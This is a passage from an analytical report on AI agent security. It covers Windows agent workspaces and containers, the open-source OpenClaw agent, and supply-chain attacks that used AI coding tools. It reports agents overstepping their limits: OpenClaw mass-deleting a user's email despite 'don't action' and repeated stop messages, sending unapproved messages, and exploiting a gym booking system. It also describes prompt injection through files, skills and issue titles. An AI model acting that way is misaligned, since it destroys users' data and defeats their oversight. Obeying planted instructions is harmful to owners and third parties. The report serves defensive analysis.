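The first agent to use the design was Copilot Actions, an experimental part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that clicks, types and scrolls in a person's apps. Microsoft began releasing it in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of Windows. According to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), the release covered a narrow set of uses and excluded the European Economic Area.

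Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes giving an agent a Windows account separate from the owner's and without administrator powers. Each file on a Windows disk has an access control list, which names the accounts that may open it, so the list can include the owner and leave out the agent. The agent works in a second Windows session, called an agent workspace, with its own desktop. The agent and the owner can work at the same time, and the agent sees little of what the owner is doing.

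When the agent needs the owner's files, it can get read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. It can also open anything that every account on the machine can open, including apps installed for all users. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the PC. The administrator is usually the owner on a home PC and often the employer on a work laptop.

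The rules for agents' access to folders changed within weeks. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported that a new switch in a November test build would let agents run in the background with access to the most-used folders. At that stage, owners could keep agents out of the folders only by turning the whole feature off. By December, newer builds showed a consent prompt and had a settings page for each agent, with options to always allow access, ask every time or never allow it. The choice still covers all six folders together.

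Microsoft lists as a principle that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and that Windows "should be able to verify" these with a tamper-evident record. The page presents this as a goal and does not describe a finished log of that kind. Microsoft has described a narrower log for connectors, small programs that accept commands in a standard form and give an agent access to some apps and system tools. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) explains that calls to the connectors in Windows' own registry go through a proxy, which identifies the caller, applies the permissions and logs every interaction. A click on the screen happens under the agent's account but does not pass through that proxy.

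In one known defect, people who tried to shut down a PC while Copilot Actions had a conversation open could be warned that someone else was still using it, because Windows treats the agent as another user.

### The sales report, twice

Consider the task of emailing the revenue figure again, this time on a Windows PC with the sales report in Documents.

Suppose first that the agent runs under the owner's account. When it opens the report, Windows finds the owner on the file's access control list and allows it. Windows would also let the agent open the tax returns, the browser's stored data and the keys that a programmer keeps in a hidden folder. The mail program is already signed in, so the agent writes the message and clicks "Send". Any system record of these actions names the owner. The owner cannot use the access control list to block the agent from Documents without also blocking themselves.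 They can end the agent's process, but any program it has started or scheduled also runs under the owner's account and is hard to tell from the owner's own programs.

If the agent has its own account, the owner chooses "Take Action" in Copilot, describes the task and waits a few moments while Copilot creates a desktop. When the agent needs access to the Documents folder, Windows shows the consent prompt. The owner agrees, and the agent reads the report. Windows refuses access to the browser's data and the hidden keys because they are outside the six folders.

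Sending the email is harder. Mail programs usually keep their account settings in a part of the owner's profile that the agent can't read, so the agent would probably find the program installed but not signed in. The owner would have to sign in on the agent's desktop or provide a connector. Inconveniences like this are one reason people run agents under their own accounts, but the extra step also means that someone has to decide whether the agent gets access to mail.

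The second arrangement gives the owner more ways to oversee the agent. They can watch its desktop and take over from it, and its actions appear under a different name from theirs. Choosing "Never allow" makes Windows deny the agent's later requests for the folders without changing the owner's access. If the agent damages files, a record of what its account changed would make the damage easier to find, but none of these measures can recall an email the agent has sent.

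The separate account also does little about prompt injection inside the allowed folders. It reduces the authority that a confused deputy can misuse, but it doesn't make the agent harder to trick. Downloads, one of the six folders, is where files from strangers arrive. If a supplier's invoice there contains hidden instructions to attach last year's tax return to the message, every access check passes, because the agent is allowed to read Downloads and Documents and to send mail.

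Microsoft calls this danger cross-prompt injection and warns that it can lead to stolen data or installed malware. Copilot Actions "may request" extra approval for sensitive steps, according to the same document. That approval is the only safeguard in the example that could protect the tax return, and it works only if the agent recognises the step as sensitive and the owner reads the prompt.

Finer permissions would help. Microsoft says an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Giving an agent write access to the family photographs when it needs only one spreadsheet violates that principle.

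### Agents as users of the computer

The December 2025 essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues for a similar design on general grounds. It claims that agents are computer users and that treating them as applications is a mistake. An agent acts with something like a person's autonomy and holds all of its user's privileges, which people seldom share even with humans they trust. Companies give each employee limited access and keep records. The essay concludes that a personal computer with an agent on it has become a multi-user machine, and that its owner should manage it that way.

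The essay proposes that the owner list what the agent may do and block everything else, using mechanisms already in Unix and Linux. The agent would get its own home folder and need explicit permission to access anything outside it. It would never get administrator's rights, and could run only a short list of commands. All its network traffic would go through a proxy that allows only permitted destinations, and the system would cap its use of the processor, memory and disk. The essay mentions a Google agent that accidentally wiped a user's entire disk. Under these rules, it could have deleted only what its own account could change.

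The network rule goes beyond the limits Microsoft listed for the Windows workspace in its 2025 documentation, which concern files and apps. Hidden text in the invoice could still fool the agent, but the rule would prevent the agent from posting the tax return to an unknown server. The agent could still email the return if the rule allowed email.

The essay also argues against letting agents work through the screen. An agent that can see the screen sees everything on it, including private messages and notifications. A person may also want an agent to draft an email but never send it, which is hard to enforce when the agent can click "Send". The essay proposes withholding the ability to send rather than trusting the agent not to use it. Apps would offer agents a separate set of commands, and a privileged system program, the broker, would collect these commands, check permissions and keep the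 log. Microsoft's connectors and proxy come close to this design, but Copilot Actions works by clicking and scrolling, the method the essay proposes replacing.

The argument is convincing on files and on records. Nobody can hold an agent to account if its actions are recorded under its owner's name. The comparison with employees is weaker. Separate accounts protect people from one another on the assumption that each knows whose orders to follow. An employee would not normally obey an instruction found in a supplier's invoice, but an agent might. An agent therefore needs tighter limits than a human colleague with the same job, and a separate account provides only some of them.

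The essay is also rather optimistic in predicting that app makers will welcome separate interfaces because they could then tell agents from people and set different rules for each. An app maker could use those rules to exclude every agent but its own. Today, an agent shut out of an app's official interface can still operate the app through the screen. If that route closes, the device's owner can restrict the agent more cleanly but loses one way to use it against the app maker's wishes. The broker would also be part of the trusted computing base, so somebody would have to vouch for whoever wrote it.

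### What changed in 2026

During 2026, Microsoft shifted its focus from the workspace to a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy that names the files and network destinations a program may use, and Windows enforces it. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview in June with two kinds of container. Process isolation puts a boundary around one program inside the user's own environment. GitHub's programming agent, Copilot CLI, adopted this method for the code it generates. Session isolation continues the 2025 approach, with a separate account, desktop, clipboard and input devices. Its first release supported only non-interactive sessions, so it could not yet fully replace a desktop that the owner could watch and take over.

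The preview had serious gaps. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) described a technical write-up that found that outbound network filtering did not yet work and that some policies were too permissive. The write-up also cited Microsoft's warning not to treat the preview's profiles as security boundaries. When Microsoft calls something a security boundary, it commits to fixing flaws that let someone cross it, and it had made that commitment for the agent workspace the previous autumn.

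eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported that MXC became generally available in October. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may read and write the site's files but may only read the production server's configuration, even if it decides that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish. This is much closer to least privilege than granting access to six folders at a time, and it includes the read-only access that Tsai found missing from Apple's beta.

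But a different party now sets the limits. In the 2025 design, the owner answers a prompt and picks a setting for each agent. In the October announcement, the boundary is "defined by the developer or organization". This is sensible for a company with an IT department, but for someone at home, the maker decides how tightly Windows confines the agent, unless the maker passes the choice on. Some makers do, as in a demonstration listed on Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* in which a Replit agent builds an app from a folder that the user selects.

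On the same page, much of the original idea is now optional. An earlier version, Microsoft's *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, presented the agent workspace as a main feature. In the newer page's example, a coding agent runs in the owner's session, and its tool calls and code "can run inside containers". This combines the two runs above, since commands sent to a container are isolated while the part of the agent that chooses them stays in the owner's session. Windows can tag the agent's processes so that a record distinguishes them from the owner's, but Microsoft said the fuller version of this, through its identity service Entra, was still to come in October.

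Employers have gained the most. Under the June plans, a company can use Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to require that agents run in containers with set file rules. Microsoft's Agent 365 service lets administrators see agents across the business, and Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. That figure covers agents of all kinds, wherever they run. In October, Microsoft was still preparing to extend Agent 365's controls to MXC containers on employees' own PCs.

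Other changes loosened the 2025 principles, which included requiring users to approve every action an agent takes. The October tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026) covers a setting that lets another Microsoft agent act automatically, for one account or all users of the PC. The same month, *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA* (Miranda, 2026) reported that the 26H2 update to Windows 11 gives the Settings app an AI agent that users cannot turn off.

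### Recall and Signal

All these arrangements depend on Microsoft, which writes the code that creates the accounts, displays the prompts and keeps the records. The history of Recall is evidence of how the company behaves in that position.

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, for a new class of PCs. The feature takes pictures of the screen every few seconds and lets the owner search everything they have seen. Microsoft stressed that the pictures never left the PC, but security researchers who got an early version running were still concerned. Kevin Beaumont reported that Recall kept the text it extracted in an ordinary database in the user's profile, and Alexander Hagenah published a tool that copied the data out. Recall showed how dangerous ambient authority can be, since a hostile program running as the owner could collect months of messages and bank pages at once.

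On June 7 Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the owner turned it on, and that viewing the pictures would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check. On June 13, five days before the new PCs went on sale, the company withdrew Recall from the launch. That September it published a redesign that encrypted the pictures, handled them in an enclave (a part of memory isolated from the rest of the system, including administrators), and let owners remove the feature. Microsoft began the general release in April 2025, with Recall off by default.

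Signal did not think this was enough. In May 2025 its Windows 11 app began blocking Recall's screenshots by default. It used a Windows setting that makes an app's window appear blank in screenshots, which video services use to prevent copying. Signal complained that Microsoft had left it no other option, because Recall gave app developers no proper way to opt out. It also warned that the setting could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, which some disabled people need, so users can turn it off.

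Recall users could already exclude Signal by hand, but a Signal conversation involves at least two people, and one can't tell whether the other's PC is recording. Walsh later raised the same objection to ChatGPT's access to Messages. Signal's default setting protects people who never chose Recall and may not have heard of it. The setting also hides Signal's window from any agent that works from ordinary screenshots.

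The protection still relies on Microsoft, the company it is aimed at, because Microsoft controls how Windows treats the mark that Signal sets. A future update could exempt Recall with no obvious sign to Signal's users. Microsoft has not indicated that it would do this.

As a test of trust, the Recall episode went better for Microsoft than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The company changed course in less than a month and fixed the main flaw, and it seems to have applied the lesson to the agent workspace, which it previewed early and left off by default. But Microsoft had been ready to ship the first version of Recall, and outsiders found the problem because they could open the database. The enclave that protects the data from thieves also makes that kind of inspection harder, so people have to rely more on Microsoft's word about how the safer version works.

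### Should the system maker build in the agent as well?

Microsoft's first argument for building these features into Windows, made in its October announcement, is that "an agent cannot be its own security authority," so the limits on it must lie outside its reach. Only the operating system can give an agent a separate account or refuse it a file. A shared system also means that developers don't each have to build their own sandbox. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted signature, so that it can block one that turns out to be malicious, and it offers all Windows customers protection against prompt injection through Defender, its antivirus software. A similar argument for Recall is that, without it, people who want a searchable record of their screen could install another company's recorder, which might protect the images less well.

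Critics answer that a built-in feature reaches people who never asked for it, creates data that did not exist before and is harder to remove than an app. The signature rule also gives Microsoft some control over agents that compete with Copilot.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly discussing different things. The argument from enforcement supports building accounts, containers and logs into the operating system. It does not show that Copilot, Recall or an agent in Settings needs to be built in, since each could be a removable app subject to the same restrictions as other developers' apps. Microsoft held Copilot Actions to this standard in 2025, when it ran under an agent account and had to request access to the six folders. That was fairer than Apple's treatment of Siri, but an agent that the owner cannot turn off would be a move away from that standard.

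### Who could see, limit and stop an agent on Windows

With the workspace, the PC's owner could watch the agent, set its access to the six folders and take over or shut it down. An administrator decided whether the PC had a workspace. With MXC, the agent's developer or the employer sets the limits, and how much the owner can see or change depends on what they provide. An agent that uses neither still runs under the owner's account, much as before.

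Microsoft could change any of this with an update, including what the prompts display and what the records contain, and it could block an agent by revoking its signature. A developer could widen an agent's policy in the next version of its app. An administrator could probably also do a good deal unseen. Under Microsoft's principles, administrators should have no special access to another person's agent, but its sixth law of security, that a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy, is a reason not to rely on that.

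## OpenClaw, an agent with its owner's full authority

Microsoft designed the agent workspace so that an agent on Windows would have fewer powers than the PC's owner. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, normally runs under its owner's account with all of the owner's powers. The owner picks the model, sets the rules, and can read or rewrite the code. No company has to approve any of this, so an OpenClaw user has more formal control over the agent than a user of Muse or Copilot. In February 2026, one owner found it very hard to exercise that control from a phone.

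The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac and released it in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, and that it can act without waiting for a request.

### How it works on a personal machine

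The central part of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a background service that macOS or Linux keeps running. It connects the owner's messaging apps to the agent, and freeCodeCamp describes its job as routing, authentication and keeping track of sessions. With OpenClaw, the task of emailing the revenue figure would go roughly like this:

1. The owner, away from home, sends the request on WhatsApp. The Gateway on their Mac receives it and checks that the sender is someone it takes orders from.
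2. OpenClaw gives the model the request, the recent conversation and its notes from earlier sessions. The model can be a commercial one in a data centre or one that runs on the Mac.
3. The model proposes a command, such as a search of the disk for the report, and OpenClaw runs it.
4. The output goes back to the model, which proposes another command. Eventually one of these sends the email, using credentials that the owner stored during setup.
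5. The Gateway tells the owner on WhatsApp that the job is done.

The agent's conversations and memory stay on the owner's machine as plain text files, according to the online guide *OpenClaw*.

By default, there is no checkpoint at the third step. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that commands run on the owner's machine without approval prompts, and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". A sandbox is available, but the owner has to turn it on. On a Mac, Apple's permissions still protect certain folders until the owner grants access to them.

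According to the same document, OpenClaw is designed for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message the agent shares its powers, and anyone who can change the settings file counts as a trusted operator. An agent that runs as its owner can usually change that file too, which puts it in O'Hara's position. OpenClaw's release notes from February 2026 include a fix for how agents write dates when they edit the settings. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, investigated OpenClaw incidents and found that changing an agent's configuration was among the most common techniques.

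### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she worked on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and had tested it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. In February she used it on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent started deleting mail anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat, which shows the agent's commands between her messages. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash everything from before February 15 that was not on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands.

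Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She killed the agent's processes there, and the deletions ended. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, when she asked the agent afterwards what had happened, it replied that she had the "right to be upset" and that it would make her request a permanent rule.

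PC Gamer suggested the story might not be real, because it seemed strange that Yue never tried the single word "stop". The account rests on her own posts and screenshots. But she published it under her own name and called it a "rookie mistake", which would be awkward for someone in her job to invent, and people type odd things when they panic.

### Which part failed

Three things could have protected Yue's email, and none of them did.

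Her instruction was the first to fail. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When the window fills, OpenClaw shortens the older material, a step called compaction. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that this removed her instruction, leaving the model with the job of clearing out the inbox but not the condition attached to it. The OECD's entry describes the agent as ignoring her commands. That is fair for the messages she sent at the end, but if Yue's diagnosis is right, the agent no longer had her original instruction.

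The remote stop command failed next. It was sensibly designed, because the software itself recognises the word "stop" and aborts the run, however the model would have interpreted the message. But the word had to be the whole message. Yue's messages were longer, so OpenClaw presumably treated them as ordinary conversation. A release numbered for February 24, the day after her post, added "stop openclaw", the exact phrase "do not do that" and stop words in other languages. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the additions include two of her three phrases, so they were very likely a response to her post. The matching is still strict, probably because otherwise any message containing "stop", such as a question about bus stops, would abort the run.

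The third failure, the lack of limits on the agent's authority, matters most because it made the other two dangerous. Yue wanted suggestions, which only required the agent to read her mail. But it could also delete her mail, and the only safeguard was a sentence in a chat. If its credentials had been read-only, or if each deletion had needed her approval, losing that sentence would have done little harm. OpenClaw's own security advice is to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance. The agent's new permanent rule protects less than such limits would, because although it is stored in a memory file that survives compaction, it is still text that a model may not follow.

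Yue's control of the computer never failed. She owned the Mac mini, nobody had locked her out of it, and killing the processes worked at once. Her difficulty was that her only connection to it from the phone ran through the agent's own software. Owning a device gives a person the power to stop an agent on it, but they also need to notice the problem in time and have a way of reaching the device that does not depend on the agent. A remote login to the Mac might have provided one. So might her mail provider's website, if she had used it to cancel the agent's access, which is the sort of off-device oversight that weakens the precondition argument. (It may also have helped afterwards. The agent was trashing Gmail messages, and Gmail normally keeps those for 30 days.)

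Other owners have reported agents exceeding their instructions. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of reported OpenClaw security problems, quotes a user who connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Failures of access control, including agents acting beyond their intended permissions, made up 35.3% of the weaknesses the study covered. This is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user encounters one.

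An agent can also harm people other than its owner. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026) summarises a case in which an owner asked an OpenClaw agent to make a gym booking. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to manipulate the queue, and the owner's control of the laptop did not protect the other people waiting.

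### Control panels on the open internet

The owner manages OpenClaw through a control panel in a web browser. The panel normally opens only on the machine running OpenClaw. Some owners made it reachable from anywhere, either by mistake when configuring it or so they could use it while away.

*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted public web pages whose titles matched that of OpenClaw's control panel. It found 21,639 on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required a token, a kind of password, before showing anything useful. At least 30% appeared to run on Alibaba's cloud, so many of these agents were on rented servers rather than personal computers.

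Other counts of exposed OpenClaw instances vary widely. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8. The security firm SecurityScorecard found over 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and later 135,000. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, of which about 15,000 could be attacked directly through known flaws.

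These surveys used different methods, so it is risky to infer a trend from them. longform.social reports that exposure fell by about 53% between February and March 31, but this compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with a later Censys count of 63,070. Censys's own count had almost tripled since January. The article also points out that closing a panel to the internet doesn't change what the agent can do on the machine, which the scans don't measure.

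SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenClaw's panel was open to the network unless the owner restricted it, while Censys found that it was closed by default. The installation method may explain the difference. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a normal installation keeps the panel private, but the ready-made container images, which people often use on servers, do not.

The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, who found hundreds of exposed servers, wrote on X that a misconfigured panel could reveal the agent's stored credentials and months of private conversations to an intruder. The intruder could also filter messages or alter the agent's replies before the owner read them. "You can manipulate what the human sees," O'Reilly wrote. This would not require touching the operating system or anything below it, so an owner who inspected the machine directly would have had a better chance of learning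 the truth than one who relied on the chat.

### Warnings to companies and the public

Bhardwaj, in *220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed. Here's How to Check Yours*, quotes advice from Microsoft's security staff that the right decision for most environments might be not to deploy OpenClaw at all. *OpenClaw Secure Builds*, a news digest, reports a warning from Dutch authorities that open-source agents could serve as "Trojan horses" for attackers. Fortune (2026) expected large companies to adopt OpenClaw slowly, though one security executive it interviewed saw little chance of suppressing employees' curiosity.

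These are warnings, and anything stronger would be difficult to enforce. An employer can ban OpenClaw from its own laptops, but nobody can shut it down everywhere, because anyone with a copy of the code can keep running it. By contrast, Meta can shut down Muse's virtual machines, and Microsoft can revoke an agent's signature.

### Hardening since February

The attention brought many security reports. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories between January 31 and April 15. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger gave a larger total of 1,309 from January 10 to April 30. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. The project was judging reports about itself, but some of the rejected complaints Steinberger lists are plainly weak, such as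 the complaint that the agent runs commands, which it was built to do.

Steinberger is less convincing about *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that the researchers disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad access to the command line and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The complaint about guardrails is reasonable, but the project's own documentation describes a default installation that runs commands without approval and has no sandbox.

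The project fixed several flaws. The February release that widened the stop command also fixed a bug that let an approval request show different text from the command that then ran. An owner who had turned approvals on might have approved a command they never saw. Over the following months, the maintainers moved features out of the core program into optional plugins, improved the logs, and kept stored credentials out of prompts and transcripts. Owners can also connect OpenAI's Codex and use its checks on individual actions.

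Others worked on containing the agent. NVIDIA contributed engineers and developed NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell. Docker (2026) offers a small virtual machine for the purpose. All the agent's network traffic passes through a proxy, which can refuse connections to unapproved addresses. The proxy also holds the keys for the model provider and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never has them and can't leak them.

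A sandbox would not have saved Yue's email, though. It protects the files and programs on the computer, but her messages were in an online account that the agent had permission to change. Even inside a virtual machine, an agent can empty a mailbox if it has a working credential and a connection to the mail service. Only a narrower credential or an approval step would prevent that.

Version 2.0 arrived in August 2026, with work from 933 contributors. According to TechSpot, secrets no longer enter the chat history, owners can restrict the agent to one workspace folder, and a one-time approval expires if an automated task starts behaving differently. The last change addresses a weakness of standing consent, where people approve one thing and later get another. The sandbox remained off by default. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026),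 a critical review in The Register added that the new store for secrets did not encrypt them on disk.

In September the project announced the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and says the project has fixed all those that needed fixing. One lesson is that when an owner withdraws a permission, the change has to apply to tasks already under way as well as to new ones. Otherwise the agent could continue a task using access its owner has revoked.

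By late 2026, a careful owner could confine OpenClaw far better than in February, but the default settings still gave the agent nearly all of its owner's powers. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a user's October test of a recent version on a Mac mini, with a small model running locally. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's built-in security audit had flagged the disabled sandbox as a critical problem. This was one test by one person, but the result matches the documentation.

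### The case for an agent of one's own

According to the version 2.0 announcement on OpenClaw's website, people should be able to own such software and shape it around their lives, without having to trust "one company, one model, or one AI provider". The Muse dispute helps show why this is a serious argument. Outsiders could test Apple's permission but not Meta's connector. If the agent had been OpenClaw, anyone could have read the code that handled Jason Aten's refusal. Steinberger claims that the software became safer quickly because of this openness, and the published advisories and the audit give his claim some support.

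Owners also gain independence by choosing the model. Someone who dislikes a provider's prices or privacy terms can switch to another and keep the agent, its memory and its settings. Running a model on their own machine also lets them keep their prompts from AI companies. If they use a commercial model, however, the provider receives whatever the model reads, including text from files stored on the owner's machine.

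Few owners will inspect the code themselves, since version 2.0 alone combined more than 16,000 sets of changes. Most rely on the maintainers and on strangers who look for flaws. Steinberger now also runs a team at OpenAI, which supplies the project with computing and security tools, while a separate foundation is meant to keep the project independent. The licence would let an owner who lost confidence in all of them keep an old version or switch to someone else's, an option that users of Windows and macOS don't have.

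The remaining objection is that the freedom is most valuable to people who know how to use it. James Wilson of the security programme Risky Business told Krebs that he would not be comfortable running an agent like this without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules. He thought many people just run it on their laptops. Even Yue, an expert, relied on a setup that had worked on a smaller inbox. Safer defaults would help both experts and novices without taking any control from owners, who could still switch them off. They would also be less convenient, which is presumably why the project has not adopted them, and Steinberger's complaints about Apple's alerts suggest that he gives convenience more weight than safety.

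### Who could see, limit and stop OpenClaw

The owner could follow the agent's work in the browser panel and read its files. They could limit the agent with a sandbox, approval prompts or narrower credentials, but had to set these up. They could stop it with the right word in a message or, more reliably, by ending its processes at the machine. A commercial model provider could see what the model received and refuse to serve the agent.

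The agent might change the owner's settings if it ran without a sandbox. An intruder in the control panel could also change them and hide the evidence from the chat. A malicious add-on from ClawHub, the project's public collection of "skills", could change them too. A tampered release of the programming tool Cline installed the agent on some people's computers without their knowledge.

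## Tampered packages and malicious add-ons

Most of OpenClaw's owners download a finished version of the program instead of building it from its published source code. They update it when a new version appears and add skills written by strangers. Supply-chain attacks exploit this by reaching people through software or add-ons they already trust. Between July 2025 and August 2026, attackers did this through OpenClaw's public collection of skills, two programming agents, and hundreds of the packages that programmers build on.

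### Thompson's compiler

The classic warning on the subject comes from Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into the form a computer runs:

1. Change the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and, when compiling it, adds a second password that the attacker knows.
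2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. So add another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and put both changes into any new compiler it produces.
3. Compile this source once, install the result as the official compiler, and delete both changes from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, and anyone may inspect it. But the installed compiler still adds the back door to every login program it compiles, and it inserts the code that does this into every new version of itself.

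Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody creates all their own code, so the lecture's subtitle is more practical in suggesting that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. Thompson added that an attacker could plant the same kind of bug at a lower level, even in a processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions, and that the bug would be harder to detect at each lower level. Thompson had read the idea for the attack in an Air Force review of Multics, an early shared operating system.

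The attackers of 2025 and 2026 used simpler methods. Most gained the ability to publish under a name people trusted, and the others published under names of their own.

### How software reaches the device

Programmers get much of their software as packages from a registry, a public collection that anyone can publish to. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm. Installing a package also installs its dependencies (the packages it relies on) and their dependencies in turn, so an owner can end up with hundreds of components they never chose. A package may include an install script, which runs automatically during installation with the same permissions as the person installing it.

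Extensions add features to another program, such as Microsoft's code editor VS Code, and often update themselves. Skills do something similar for an agent. According to VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, an OpenClaw skill consists of a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, and most users get their skills from ClawHub. The scripts carry the same risk as any other program, but the text file adds a newer risk. The agent follows the file as guidance its owner has chosen, so malicious instructions in it are in effect a prompt injection that the owner chose to install.

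Digital signatures give only limited help. A signature shows that someone used a particular key to sign a file and that nobody has altered the file since. It can't show whether the signer meant well, had stolen the key, or signed a file that already contained harmful code added by someone else. Signatures are more useful for blocking a bad program after an attack.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q is a programming assistant available as a VS Code extension. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, attributes tampering with the extension to an access token with excessive permissions, which an outsider used to add code to the extension's public source. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

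Part of the addition consisted of plain-English instructions to an AI agent. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the text, which told the agent to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete its owner's cloud resources. Unlike an ordinary wiping program, it relied on an agent to carry out the deletion.

The code failed to run, which AWS attributes to a syntax error. According to SC Media, the hacker said that the wiper was defective by design and that the aim was to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. On either account, a flaw in the attacker's code, rather than any Amazon safeguard, protected Amazon's customers.

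The hacker added the code on July 13 and Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on July 17, according to Red Hot Cyber. AWS had replaced that version by July 23, so it was available for six days at most. People had installed the extension more than 950,000 times, but that total covers every version, so the number who received 1.84.0 must be smaller.

Security researchers noticed the change and reported it. An owner would have had little chance of noticing it, since the update came from Amazon by the usual route and had no visible effect. Amazon's first notice, on July 23, did not help either, since it stated that the issue had not affected any end users. Two days later, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code and told customers to stop using version 1.84.0. McLaughlin wrote in The Information that if the hacker was testing Amazon's candour, AWS failed the test.

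### Nx, August 2025

A month later, attackers used AI agents that were already on their victims' computers. They got in through Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript programs. According to the maintainers' account in *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an automated check on proposed changes to Nx ran the title of a proposal as commands. An attacker wrote a malicious title, gained control of the project's automated jobs and stole the token that let Nx publish on npm. This was easier because Nx still had an old default that gave automated jobs write access. GitHub, which hosts the project's source, had removed that default for new projects in 2023 but left existing projects as they were.

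On August 26, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on npm for four hours. An install script searched each computer for passwords and keys, then posted what it found in a public GitHub repository. It also tried to get the victim's AI tools to help. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) lists these tools as Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, and describes this as one of the first documented supply-chain attacks of its kind.

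An agent is convenient for a thief because it already has access to the owner's files, can search them from a plain-language description, and would appear in any record of the search as a tool the owner chose. Approval prompts may not help, because a program running as the owner can sometimes start the agent with the prompts turned off.

Nx had about six million installs a week, far more than the number of victims. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* says that thousands of developers lost data. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a blogger's analysis, gives more exact figures of 2,180 GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories, but it is less authoritative than the maintainers' report. The damage continued after the malicious packages were gone. Two days after the first attack, the thieves used stolen credentials to make some victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's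 *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

Members of the Nx community reported the fake packages. The maintainers could tell that the packages were fake because they lacked provenance, a signed statement of the source and build process a package came from. But npm accepts packages without provenance, so people's computers had installed the fakes anyway.

Owners could have found an unfamiliar repository in their GitHub account, or a new line in a startup file with a command to shut down the computer. Some had not asked for an update because Nx Console, an editor extension, had been fetching the malicious versions automatically, according to Safety's timeline.

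### Cline, February 2026

In December 2025 the developers of Cline, an open-source programming agent, set up Claude to sort the reports filed on Cline's GitHub page and let it run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report with a title that Claude might treat as an instruction. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the sorting job had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published new releases. An attacker could leave files there for the publishing job to run, and so obtain the publishing credentials.

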